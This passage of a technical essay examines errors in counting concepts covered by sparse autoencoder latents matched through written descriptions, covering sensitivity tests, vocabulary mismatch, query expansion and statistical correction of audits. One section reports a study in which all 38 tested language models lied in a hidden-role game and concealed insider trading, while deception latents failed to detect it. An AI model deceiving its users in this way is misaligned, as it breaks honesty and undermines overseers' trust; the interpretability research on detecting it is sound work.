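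McCann's alternative, which takes fewer resources, divides a description's detection score by the number of latents that share it. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even when the listed concept is plural nouns. The penalty also would not apply to a latent described as "nouns in the plural", because the wording differs. For a coverage count, it seems better to list how many latents share each matched description and read the matches where that number is large and the concept is narrow.

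### Latents that stay inactive on the concept

A description can fit every passage that activates a latent and still produce a bad match if the latent is inactive on most other passages about the concept. Looking only at activating examples will miss this problem because they exclude the passages where the latent is inactive.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works without descriptions. They show a language model 15 activating examples of a latent and ask for ten new texts with the same properties. They then run the new texts through the model and the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

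In early trials, adding a description to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because descriptions were sometimes too general, so they left descriptions out. Comparing texts written from the description with texts modelled on the examples can therefore help locate a fault. If only the texts modelled on the examples activate the latent, the description is probably too broad or wrong. If neither kind activates it, the latent itself is unreliable.

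Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 passed their filters. Among the 1,347 that also had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. They also asked people to compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with its real activating examples. The raters called 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent. So the low sensitivity scores mostly come from the latents, not from badly written texts.

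The true error rate is likely to be higher than 6%, which would itself be tolerable for most coverage counts. The filters excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped responding when Tian and colleagues shortened their examples. Together, the filters removed 79% of the latents in dictionaries of this size. Matching a list of boroughs or rare diseases depends heavily on rare latents, for which the study has no data.

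The test also sets an easier standard than a coverage count does, because it measures whether a latent responds to texts like its own examples, not whether it responds to the concept a rater would read into the description. A latent for watermelons in recipes could have a sensitivity of 1 and still not respond to text about a farmer's watermelon crop.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent for mathematics that stays inactive on algebra because an algebra latent is active instead. Training rewards this because the SAE uses one fewer active latent. If "mathematics" is on the list, the general latent would match though it misses algebra, and its description might be accurate for the geometry and statistics it still responds to.

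Average sensitivity also falls as SAEs get larger. Tian and colleagues found averages of 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. They saw the same decline across seven SAE designs.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) think dictionary size may not be the real cause, at least in SAEs that keep only the $K$ highest-scoring latents. They trained small SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $K$, and tested whether latents stayed active when a sentence was reworded. For their rarer latents, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as $K$ rose from 32 to 128. Changing the dictionary size made a difference of only about two percentage points.

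Allowing more active latents makes them less reliable because, as Huang and colleagues explain, a higher $K$ puts the cut-off in a crowded part of the ranking. With $K$ at 128, the last latent to make the cut and the first to miss it differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% when $K$ was 32. When two latents are this close, a small change in wording can swap them. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%.

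Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect. Among SAEs of the same size, those with more active latents had higher average sensitivity. The two studies differ enough that both may be right. Huang and colleagues' result is for rarer latents in dictionaries of at most 12,288. Even these were active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, far more often than a latent for a London borough would be. Neither study gives a rule for choosing an SAE whose latents will be reliable on a particular list, so the matched latents need their own test.

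Whoever runs the search also has to decide how many passages about a concept a latent can miss before the match counts as false. A latent that is active on 30% of the passages about a concept, and on nothing else, has perfect precision but an F1 of only about 0.46. That recall would be enough to show that the SAE learned something about the concept, but far too low for a detector. It makes sense to set the minimum recall before looking at the matches.

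### The deception latents

*The Secret Agenda*, the study of lying in a party game, is a more extreme case, because the matched latents were inactive in most situations that someone searching for "deception" might care about. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave each model the transcript of a game in its sixth round, in which the model was secretly the leader of one side and the other players were demanding to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once.

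In the Gemma part of the study, DeLeeuw and colleagues examined latents from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs. The two deception latents already mentioned were inactive in most of the lies, as were those for "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Of the latents expected to activate, only the one described as "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably. The four deception latents were also inactive on selected examples of a model concealing insider trading.

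The descriptions could be wrong. The failure rates that He and colleagues measured make this plausible for any one latent, but it seems less likely to explain all four. At least one latent's inactivity is consistent with an accurate description, since a latent for misinformation in the news should be inactive during a party game.

A more likely explanation is that the latents respond to text about deception, not to the act of deceiving. A model that falsely writes that it belongs to the Liberal team uses the same words as an honest player, so a latent that responds to words such as "betrayed" or "tricked" stays inactive. Testing the same latents on stories about betrayal would help decide between these explanations, since a latent with a wrong description should be inactive there too.

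For a similar reason, the secrecy latent's activity is weaker evidence of lying than it first appears. The whole transcript is about hidden roles, so the latent may be responding to the subject of the game. Showing that it tracks lying would require comparison games in which the model told the truth and the latent was less active.

There might also be no single latent for strategic lying, because the model spreads the relevant information over many latents. DeLeeuw and colleagues consider this possible. They raised and lowered more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. Doing the same with a latent for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method works for at least some topics. But this experiment tests whether a latent causes lying, and a latent could reliably detect lies without affecting whether the model tells them.

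Their other evidence comes from 149 prompts about insider trading, where the overall pattern of SAE activity separated responses that made the trade from responses that refused. The latents that differed most had descriptions such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These descriptions would fit any response that places an order, honest or not, so the result is only weak evidence about deception. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, built from many latents, is somewhat better evidence that a combination of latents carries the information, but it doesn't rule out a single good latent.

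The study is small, with between 2 and 30 trials for each model in the game, and its data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. This may not matter much for a coverage count. If the listed concept is "lying by the model", these four latents don't justify counting it as found under any of the three explanations. If the concept is "text about deception", the match is correct if the latents are narrow and false if their descriptions are wrong. If the entry is just "deception", the rater has to choose between the two meanings, and the descriptions will nearly always favour "text about deception" because explainers only see text.

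Choosing latents by their activity doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that were more active on text containing step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tested whether inserting particular tokens into other text was enough to activate these latents, and had a language model search for counterexamples. The search produced non-reasoning text that activated the latents and reasoning text that didn't, and the study identified no genuine reasoning latents. The later version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple cues that tend to occur alongside reasoning.

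The same risk applies to any listed concept that names something a model does, such as flattering the user or refusing a request. Checking such a match requires texts in which the model shows the behavior without mentioning it, and texts that mention the behavior while the model does something else.

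## Misses from differences in wording

Some misses happen because the description names the concept in words the searcher didn't try. Others happen because the explainer left the concept out of the description, and no search of the descriptions will find those. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which kind of miss is likely.

### Where the concept gets lost

These examples are invented. In each one, the latent does represent the listed concept.

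| Cause | Listed concept | Description | Can a reader recover the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or technical name | Paracetamol | "acetaminophen and its dosage" | Yes |
| Minor part of a long description | Bail | "court procedure, sentencing and legal fees, with some mentions of bail" | Yes |
| Higher level | Lambeth | "places in south London" | Only the category |
| Surface form | Stagflation | "words starting with sta" | No |
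| One typical context | Anaesthesia | "dental surgery" | No |
| Input instead of output | Apologies | "the ends of customer complaints" | No |

Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same drug, so this kind of miss mainly affects string searches.

In the bail example, by contrast, a string search finds the word, but an embedding search may rank the description low because its vector represents the whole text, which is mostly about other things. A strict match rule would also reject the description because bail isn't its main subject. Latents with two unrelated meanings are prone to this. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responds both to clothing and to the name Ernest. An explainer shown mostly clothing examples could easily mention the name last or omit it.

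The explainer has described the latent for Lambeth by its wider category, "places in south London". A rater applying a strict rule will reject this description for Lambeth, which produces a miss. If the rule is loose, the rater will accept it for Lambeth but also for Croydon and Lewisham, which produces two false matches.

A language model may split a rare word like "stagflation" into pieces such as "sta", "gfl" and "ation", and the latent may be active only on the first piece. The explainer then receives many passages with only "sta" marked, so it describes the spelling.

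An explainer can describe a typical context instead of the concept when the strongest activating examples all come from similar documents. The experts in the *DECODE* study labelled clear patterns that the explainers had missed as "missed context" or "missed syntax". But a narrow description can also be accurate. If an SAE has split anaesthesia into separate latents for dental anaesthesia, epidurals and general anaesthesia, a strict match rule may reject all three descriptions, even though the latents together cover the concept well.

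The latent for apologies is active at the end of a complaint and makes the model write an apology, but a standard explainer is never shown this effect. The "reputation" latent had the same problem, and the hand check by Parkhamchuk and Payne suggests that the problem may be fairly common.

### The vocabulary problem

Researchers studied this difficulty long before SAEs, in early computer systems where users had to type the word a designer had chosen for a command or file. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) examined the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five domains. In every domain, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time.

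The same group had published detailed figures in an earlier article, part of The Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). It covers typists' words for text-editing operations, descriptions of 50 common objects, categories for items on a sale noticeboard, and cooks' keywords for 188 recipes. The main measure is the probability that two randomly chosen people use the same first word or phrase for an object. If $p_w$ is the share of people who use word $w$, this probability is

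$$r = \sum_w p_w^2$$

If half of users say "delete", 30% say "remove" and 20% say "erase", two users chosen at random will use the same word with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%, even with only three words in use. Measured rates of agreement ranged from 7% for editing operations to 18% for recipes.

Choosing a better name reduced misses but still left many. When Furnas and colleagues used the most popular name for each object instead of one person's choice, the chance of matching a user's word rose to between 15% and 36%. With the three most popular names, it rose to between 37% and 67%. For the common objects, even 15 names covered only 60% to 80% of the words people used.

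Expertise didn't increase agreement either. Two expert cooks writing keywords for other experts chose the same first keyword 11% of the time, while two novices writing for novices agreed 32% of the time. The study had only eight cooks at each skill level, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result doesn't support the idea that specialists converge on standard terms.

The study of common objects is the closest to an explainer's task, because people described each object instead of naming it. About 60% of the time they gave a broader category, sometimes with details that narrowed it down, and about 20% of the time they listed examples, such as "Harley" and "Suzuki" for a motorcycle. Explainers also give broader categories, such as "noble gases" for neon, and examples, as in "orchestral instruments such as the harp". Yet other people who read the complete descriptions guessed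 the object on the first try more than 80% of the time. This is a good reason to have a language model read whole descriptions instead of searching for single words.

### Explainers with a shared style

The 7% to 18% figures measure how often people agree on a first word, so they don't estimate how many concepts a description search will miss. One language model working from one prompt may well vary its wording less than two dozen cooks. But the search depends on agreement between the explainer and whoever wrote the concept list. If the explainer always writes "acetaminophen", a searcher who types "paracetamol" will always miss those descriptions. Because the explainer's wording is consistent, adding that one synonym to the search fixes every miss of this type.

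Explainers also vary their wording more than their shared style suggests. Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe five random latents from each layer of GPT-2 small, five times each, using different samples of the latent's activating examples. The descriptions were never identical with Neuronpedia's version of the method from Paulo and colleagues. They were identical 12.2% of the time with the older method from Bills and colleagues, which produces much shorter descriptions.

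This test is very strict because it counts two descriptions as different if they differ by one word, even though a search might find both. In another example from the same work, two latents in different layers respond to the token "Advertisement", and their descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers". A case-insensitive string search for "advertisement" finds both. So the result shows that wording varies from run to run, but not how often the variation causes a miss.

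People overcome the vocabulary problem partly by talking to each other. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that people in different conversations chose the same terms for a common object only 10% of the time, whereas partners in the same conversation settled on shared terms. An explainer has no conversation with whoever wrote the concept list, because the pipeline usually describes each latent in a separate prompt.

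However, the searcher can adapt to the explainer's wording. In one of Brennan's experiments, people typed questions to a simulated computer system that sometimes answered with a different term. They switched to that term 37% of the time at the next opportunity, even though their own word had worked. A searcher can deliberately adopt the explainer's terms by reading a few hundred descriptions before writing the queries. Having a language model write the concept list might also reduce the difference in wording, since its vocabulary is probably closer to the explainer's, but none of these studies measures the effect.

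### Expanding the query

Query expansion means searching for additional terms along with the concept's name:

1. List the concept's synonyms, abbreviations and alternative spellings, using a reference work or a language model.
2. If the match rule allows subsets, add the names of narrower concepts.
3. Search for every term and pool the results.
4. Judge each result against the original concept, not against the term that found it.

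Suppose the listed concept is "heart attack". The searcher adds the medical name "myocardial infarction", its abbreviation "MI", the narrower term "STEMI" (a severe type of heart attack) and "cardiac arrest". The last of these is a mistake. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops beating effectively, which a heart attack can cause but which is a different condition. The search accepts only whole words, and the dictionary contains these invented descriptions:

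| Description | Names a heart attack, or a type of one? | Found by "heart attack" | Found by the expanded query |
|---|---|---|---|
| "myocardial infarction and its treatment" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "patients with STEMI" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "cardiac arrest and resuscitation" | No | No | Yes |
| "codes for US states, such as MI and OH" | No | No | Yes |

The original query finds nothing, so the count records heart attack as absent. The expanded query finds the first two descriptions and corrects the miss. It also returns two wrong descriptions, but these don't change the count because heart attack already has a correct match.

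If a dictionary contained only the last two descriptions, the original query would correctly return nothing. The expanded query would return both, and counting either as a match would wrongly record heart attack as found. A careful reader in the fourth step would reject both, as long as the prompt names the original concept. If the prompt instead asks whether the description fits "any of these terms", a model could reasonably accept "cardiac arrest and resuscitation".

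The benefit of expansion can be large. *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"* (Durusau, 2010) quotes Furnas and colleagues, who put the improvement from rich lists of alternative names at three to five times the original success rate. That figure is for people typing words into computer systems that recognized few alternative names, so a search that already uses embeddings has less to gain.

The number of false matches from expansion depends on how similar the listed concepts are. In the data from The Bell System Technical Journal, two people who used the same word meant the same item 62% of the time for goods on the sale noticeboard, but only 13% of the time for recipes. Pairs of objects that participants picked out as similar shared names significantly more often than random pairs. A list of London boroughs or related drugs will therefore tend to produce more false matches than a list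 of unrelated concepts.

Common words also identified objects slightly less precisely than rare ones, with correlations between -0.16 and -0.30. This suggests adding specific synonyms such as "myocardial infarction" before general ones such as "heart problem". Very short abbreviations are an exception, because "MI" reliably means a heart attack only in medical text.

For a coverage count, it's safer to search for several short terms separately than to combine them in one long query. The searcher can then see which term found each description and drop any term that returns mostly wrong matches.

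An embedding search makes expanding the search terms less necessary, but it also tends to return related concepts such as cardiac arrest. It does not help find a stagflation latent described as "words starting with sta", because that description has little in common with stagflation in wording or meaning. When the explainer has left out the concept, the description itself has to change.

### Several descriptions per latent

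Having several explainers describe every latent can recover a missing concept. The searcher runs each query over all the descriptions and counts the concept as found if any description passes the match rule. A second explainer might recognise stagflation where the first wrote about spelling, or mention bail at the start of its description instead of the end.

Suppose a concept has one latent, and each of three explainers has an independent 60% chance of naming the concept in its description. The chance that at least one does is

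$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$$

so the chance of a miss falls from 40% to about 6%. But there are now three times as many descriptions that could match by mistake. With 65,536 latents and one error per 100,000 comparisons, the chance of at least one false match for an absent concept rises from about 48% to 86%.

Requiring two of a latent's three descriptions to match would remove nearly all of these false matches if they were independent, but the chance of finding the real latent would be about 65%, hardly better than with one explainer. A sensible compromise is to treat a latent as a candidate if any of its three descriptions matches, and then test it on text about the concept.

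The independence assumption is too optimistic because explainers that see the same 40 passages will often overlook the same thing, and they may also make the same wrong generalisation. Giving each explainer a different sample of activating examples, or including texts where the latent is inactive, should make their descriptions more varied than changing the model alone would.

For latents like the one for apologies, at least one description should come from the latent's effect on the model's output. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does this for SAEs trained on a vision model. It feeds the vision model a blank white image, artificially activates one latent, and has the attached language model describe the image. Since the image is blank, the description should reflect the latent's effect.

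For language models, an option that takes less compute is to multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into scores for the next token. The highest scores show which words the latent directly makes more likely. Li and colleagues show these words in their tool, and for their plant latent the words included "plant", "plants" and "planted". For the apology latent, the list might include "sorry", which would recover the miss. However, a latent can make a word more likely while staying inactive on text about the word's concept, so the concept list should specify whether such a latent counts.

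### Structured descriptions

Boggust and colleagues try to reduce variation in wording by having the explainer write in a small formal language, which they call semantic regexes. The name comes from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The language has three basic elements:

- A symbol is an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` fits only "color".
- A lexeme is a word in all its forms. `[:lexeme color:]` also fits "colors" and "coloring".
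- A field is a category of meaning. `[:field color:]` fits "red" and "blue".

An explainer can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a latent that responds to times followed by "p.m.".

To use this in a coverage count, the searcher would generate new descriptions for the whole dictionary and write each listed concept in the same language. Distinguishing between elements is useful here because a search for colours should accept the field but reject the symbol, which only represents the word "color". An explainer writing in ordinary English might describe either latent as "color" or "references to color", so the reader could not tell them apart.

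In the consistency test on GPT-2, semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two methods that use ordinary language. The two "Advertisement" latents also received the same semantic regex. Even so, the wording still differed about two-thirds of the time. Shorter descriptions are also more likely to match whatever the method, and the median semantic regex was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for the method that scored 0%.

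Restricting the language didn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Boggust and colleagues scored 100 latents per layer in three dictionaries, and the semantic regexes performed about as well as ordinary descriptions overall. They also asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions of 12 latents and write phrases that would or would not activate them. The experts did at least as well with the semantic regexes on 9 of the 12.

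Searches can still miss latents described in the language, for several reasons. Many expressions can describe the same latent. For example, the explainer sometimes writes `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes adds "Fruit" as an alternative. The explainer also chooses the field names. If it writes `[:field noble gas:]`, a search for "inert gas" can miss the latent, and someone searching for "neon" needs to know that neon is a noble gas.

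Short descriptions can also cause false matches by leaving out a necessary restriction. One latent responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, and the explainer wrote `[:field musician:]`. Boggust and colleagues point out that this description wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would strongly activate the latent. If the concept list included "guitarists" and broader categories counted as matches, the search would falsely match that concept to this latent.

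### Naming latents from a fixed vocabulary

Another solution is to choose the names in advance, so that the explainer and the searcher can't use different words. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, do this for CLIP, a model trained to give images and their captions similar vectors. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and turned the 20,000 most common English words into vectors with CLIP's text encoder. Each latent gets the word whose vector is closest to the latent's direction. If $p_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $V$ is the vocabulary and $T(v)$ is the vector for word $v$, then

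$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{v \in V}\; \cos\big(p_i,\, T(v)\big)$$

This requires no explainer and no activating examples. If the vocabulary is the concept list, every latent's name is an entry on the list, so differences in wording cannot cause a miss.

Naming each latent after the nearest concept on the list gives every latent a name, even if it represents nothing on the list. With 200 concepts and 16,384 latents, each concept would be the nearest name for about 82 latents on average, so most of the list would probably count as found whatever the SAE had learned.

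Rao and colleagues originally gave two latents, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, the same name, "bridge". When they removed that word from the vocabulary, the nearest remaining names were "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge. A coverage count for European cities that used only city names as its vocabulary could therefore count a latent for arch bridges as one for Prague.

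Requiring a minimum similarity removes some of these errors. In one study, human raters judged the names less accurate when the similarity between the latent and its name was lower. Rao and colleagues used a threshold in a small test where the vocabulary was a set of labelled attributes for photographs of scenes. The attributes they found had an 18.3% overlap with the true labels, calculated as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Comparing the photographs directly with the attribute names, without an SAE, gave 22.0%. These scores don't show how many names were wrong, because the SAE result also depends on how well the latents work.

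Adding thousands of words that aren't on the concept list would also help, because a bridge latent could then take the name "bridge" instead of "prague". The extra names can cause misses, though. When Rao and colleagues added the phrases "christmas tree" and "tree in field", two latents named "tree" took those names instead. If "tree" is on the concept list, a program that looks for that exact name now misses both latents. The searcher would have to group narrower names under each listed concept, which brings back some of the work of query expansion.

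The method also depends on CLIP embedding images and words in the same space. An SAE trained on a language model's activations has no text encoder guaranteed to match its directions. Projecting a latent onto the model's next-token scores is the closest simple equivalent, but it gives tokens instead of concepts and works poorly for latents that affect the output indirectly.

### Rare and specialist concepts

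Misses are probably more common for rare and specialist concepts. This is an inference from how explainers work, since no study in this literature seems to have measured how the miss rate of a description search varies with the concept's frequency.

A latent for a rare concept has few activating examples, and these may come from only one or two kinds of document, so the explainer is more likely to describe the context instead of the concept. An explainer that doesn't recognise a specialist term may give only a broad category such as "medical terminology". Models also tend to split rare words into more pieces, which makes descriptions of spelling more likely. Many specialist concepts have several names, such as a drug's generic and brand names or a species' common and Latin names. The expert cooks' low agreement suggests that specialists don't all choose the same one.

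Rare concepts with one distinctive name, such as ytterbium, should still be easy to find if the explainer's descriptions mention them. Searches are most likely to miss a rare concept that has several names and belongs to a category that the explainer identifies more reliably than the concept itself.

Browsing can recover some of these misses. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that query-based tools give little help in finding rare or isolated latents. It introduces Concept Explorer, which arranges latents on a map by the similarity of their descriptions and lets users zoom in from broad groups to individual latents. Someone looking for a rare heart condition could look through the cardiology group and notice a description they wouldn't have thought to search for. But the map uses the same descriptions, so a cardiac latent described in terms of spelling would be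 in the wrong place.

If searches do miss rare concepts more often, counts based on descriptions will exaggerate how much worse an SAE covers them. This could affect the relation between frequency and coverage that Templeton and colleagues found, because their rater judged each concept from written descriptions. The rater could have counted a rare element as absent even though its latent was among the five candidates, because Sonnet had described that latent as "chemistry". Such misses are unlikely to explain the whole relation, since Klotz and colleagues, who didn't use descriptions, also found a rare concept without a latent of its own.

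## Auditing the matches and correcting the count

The number of false matches and misses in a coverage count depends on the concept list, the explainer, the search and the match rule, so error rates from one study are a poor guide to another. To audit a particular count, researchers can take a sample of the listed concepts, test on new text whether the dictionary has a latent for each one, and compare the results with the count to estimate how far off it is. A sample of about a hundred concepts is enough for a rough correction.

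### How to run the audit

The audit should judge concepts, not individual matches, because coverage is measured in concepts. A concept with three matches still belongs in the count even if two of them are false.

1. Decide what a latent must do to pass. For example, it might have to be active on at least seven of ten texts about the concept and on at most one of ten texts about closely related things.
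2. Draw one random sample from the concepts that the search counted as found and another from those it counted as absent.
3. For each counted concept, write new texts and test every latent that the search matched to it. If at least one latent passes, the dictionary covers the concept.
4. For each concept counted as absent, prompt the model with the concept, see which latents are most active, and test those in the same way. Do this too for any counted concept whose matched latents all failed.
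5. Record what share of the counted concepts the dictionary doesn't cover, and what share of the supposedly absent ones it does.

Step 4 includes some counted concepts because a search can count a concept correctly even when it picks the wrong latent. For example, it might match helium to a latent for party balloons and miss the real helium latent. Helium still belongs in the count because it does have a latent.

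Wu and colleagues used a method in *AxBench* that is easy to copy for writing the texts. They gave a language model ordinary instructions and had it work the concept into each answer. Their basic contrast texts were answers to random instructions, and they reused these for every concept to save money. For harder contrasts, they had the model find related words with several meanings and write texts that used a different meaning. For the element lead, these might be texts about lead singers. If the list contains closely related concepts, each one also needs contrast texts about the others, such as texts about Islington when checking the match for Camden.

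It's better to take the basic contrast texts from a natural corpus than to ask a model for texts that avoid the concept. Puri and colleagues used a natural corpus because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. For the texts about the concept, Tian and colleagues found that asking a model for ten in one request produced more variety than asking for them separately.

The texts can make the test too easy. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) lists *AxBench* scores for one layer of a small Gemma model. A classifier trained only on which words each text contained had an average AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE latents. On texts like these, a latent for a word could be mistaken for a latent for the concept, so some of the texts should describe the concept without naming it.

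Another good test is to change one thing at a time. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. In text, one could replace "helium" with "neon" in a sentence. If the latent matched to helium stays active, it is responding to something both sentences share. In their tests, larger dictionaries matched the human labels better but tended to respond worse to these changes, so a latent that fits labelled data well could still fail this test.

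The pass standard should also set a minimum activation strength. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge latent activated strongly almost only on references to the bridge, but also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. If any activation above zero counts, this latent could pass as a match for Alcatraz. They also tested it on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and it had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. Encyclopedia articles are a convenient source of text that wasn't written for the test, although one sentence per language is a small sample.

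### Looking for a latent that the search missed

The prompt method in step 4 comes from the Claude 3 Sonnet study, where the candidates were the five most active latents on the last token. An audit should use several prompts and more than five candidates, because if it misses a concept's latent, the dictionary will seem not to cover that concept.

A more thorough option is to score every latent on labelled texts, keep the best one, and test it on texts not used to choose it. Wu and colleagues found better latents this way than the ones whose descriptions named the concepts. The separate texts are essential because, with 16,384 latents to choose from, one may well fit a small set of texts by luck.

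Neither method can prove that a latent doesn't exist, so an audit will tend to underestimate the number of misses. A latent can also pass the audit by luck. Running the same tests on an SAE with random directions, as *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* does, is a useful check for this. If nearly as many concepts pass with the random SAE as with the real one, the pass standard is too lenient.

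People who judge the texts or the latents shouldn't know whether the search counted the concept. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue, and compared its verdicts with human labels. The labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges could have biased the labels toward it. Tian and colleagues hid where each text came from and mixed in real activating examples and texts for unrelated latents. Raters who misjudge these controls are probably unreliable on the other texts.

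### The correction formula

Let $\pi$ be the true share of listed concepts that the dictionary covers, and $p$ the share that the search counted. The two are related through the search's sensitivity, $Se$, which is the chance that it counts a covered concept, and its specificity, $Sp$, which is the chance that it leaves out an uncovered one.

The counted concepts include covered ones that the search found, which make up $Se \cdot \pi$ of the list, and uncovered ones that it credited by mistake, which make up $(1-Sp)(1-\pi)$. Adding them gives

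$$p = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Collecting the terms with $\pi$ gives $p = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\pi + (1 - Sp)$, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way for medical tests, the use Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to correct scores from language models that act as judges, which is close to what a reading model does in a description search.

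Suppose a search counts 120 of 200 concepts as found, so $p$ is 0.60. All the figures for this list are invented. If $Se$ is 0.80 and $Sp$ is 0.70, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.80 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.60$$

The corrected figure is the same as the original, but the count is far from accurate:

| | Covered | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 96 | 24 | 120 |
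| Not counted | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The search wrongly credited 24 concepts and wrongly left out another 24, so the total happened to be right. But someone who used the matches to build detectors would find no suitable latent for one in five of the counted concepts. Errors also partly cancel in real data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge wrongly accepted 8 titles and wrongly rejected 16, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only four percentage points.

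With other error rates, the same observed 60% can mean something quite different:

| Se | Sp | True share | Wrongly credited | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 60% | 24 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 50% | 30 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 73% | 3 | 29 |

### A direct estimate from the audit

The audit doesn't measure sensitivity and specificity directly, because it samples concepts according to whether the search counted them. In the invented example, suppose it tests 50 counted concepts and finds that the dictionary covers 40 of them (80%). It also tests 50 uncounted concepts and finds that the dictionary covers 15 (30%). The simplest estimate applies these shares to the whole list:

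$$\hat{\pi} = 0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

With $n$ checks in each group, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.60^2 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{n} + \frac{0.40^2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}{n}}$$

which is about ±8 percentage points when $n$ is 50. This treats the samples as small parts of large groups. Here they include 50 of the 120 counted concepts and 50 of the 80 uncounted ones, so the margin for these particular 200 concepts is closer to ±6 points. Testing all 200 would remove the sampling error altogether, and for a list this short it may be worth the effort.

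Testing 100 random concepts and ignoring the search results would give a margin of about ±10 points. Using the search results narrows it to ±8. In this example, the description search adds about as much precision as 30 more checks would. That's a fairly small gain, though a more accurate search would add more.

The audit tested equal numbers of concepts that the search counted and concepts it did not. The counted group is larger, so each audited concept from it represents more of the list. Treating the 100 audited concepts as one sample ignores this difference and gives the wrong sensitivity and specificity. The search counted 40 of the 55 audited concepts that the dictionary covers, for a sensitivity of 0.73, and left out 35 of the 45 that it does not cover, for a specificity of 0.78. With these values, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true share of 75%, which is 15 points too high.

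The correct weights are 2.4 for each counted concept (120 divided by 50) and 1.6 for each uncounted one (80 divided by 50). Sensitivity is then 96 out of 120, or 0.80, and specificity is 56 out of 80, or 0.70. With these rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 60%, the same as the direct estimate. The two always agree when the weights are right, so the formula is unnecessary for a list that has had its own audit.

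### Carrying the error rates to another list

The formula is more useful when someone wants to correct a count for a second list without auditing it. Suppose the same search counts only 80 of 200 concepts on a new, also invented, list. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.70 - 1}{0.50} = 0.20$$

Reusing the 80% and 30% from the first audit would instead give 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 50%.

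If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both lists, 20% is right and 50% is badly wrong. The share of counted concepts that are really covered depends on how many the dictionary covers in the first place, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* shows for medical tests:

$$\frac{Se \cdot \pi}{Se \cdot \pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

This share falls from 80% on the first list to 40% (0.16 / 0.40) on the new one, because the new list has many more uncovered concepts that the search can match by mistake.

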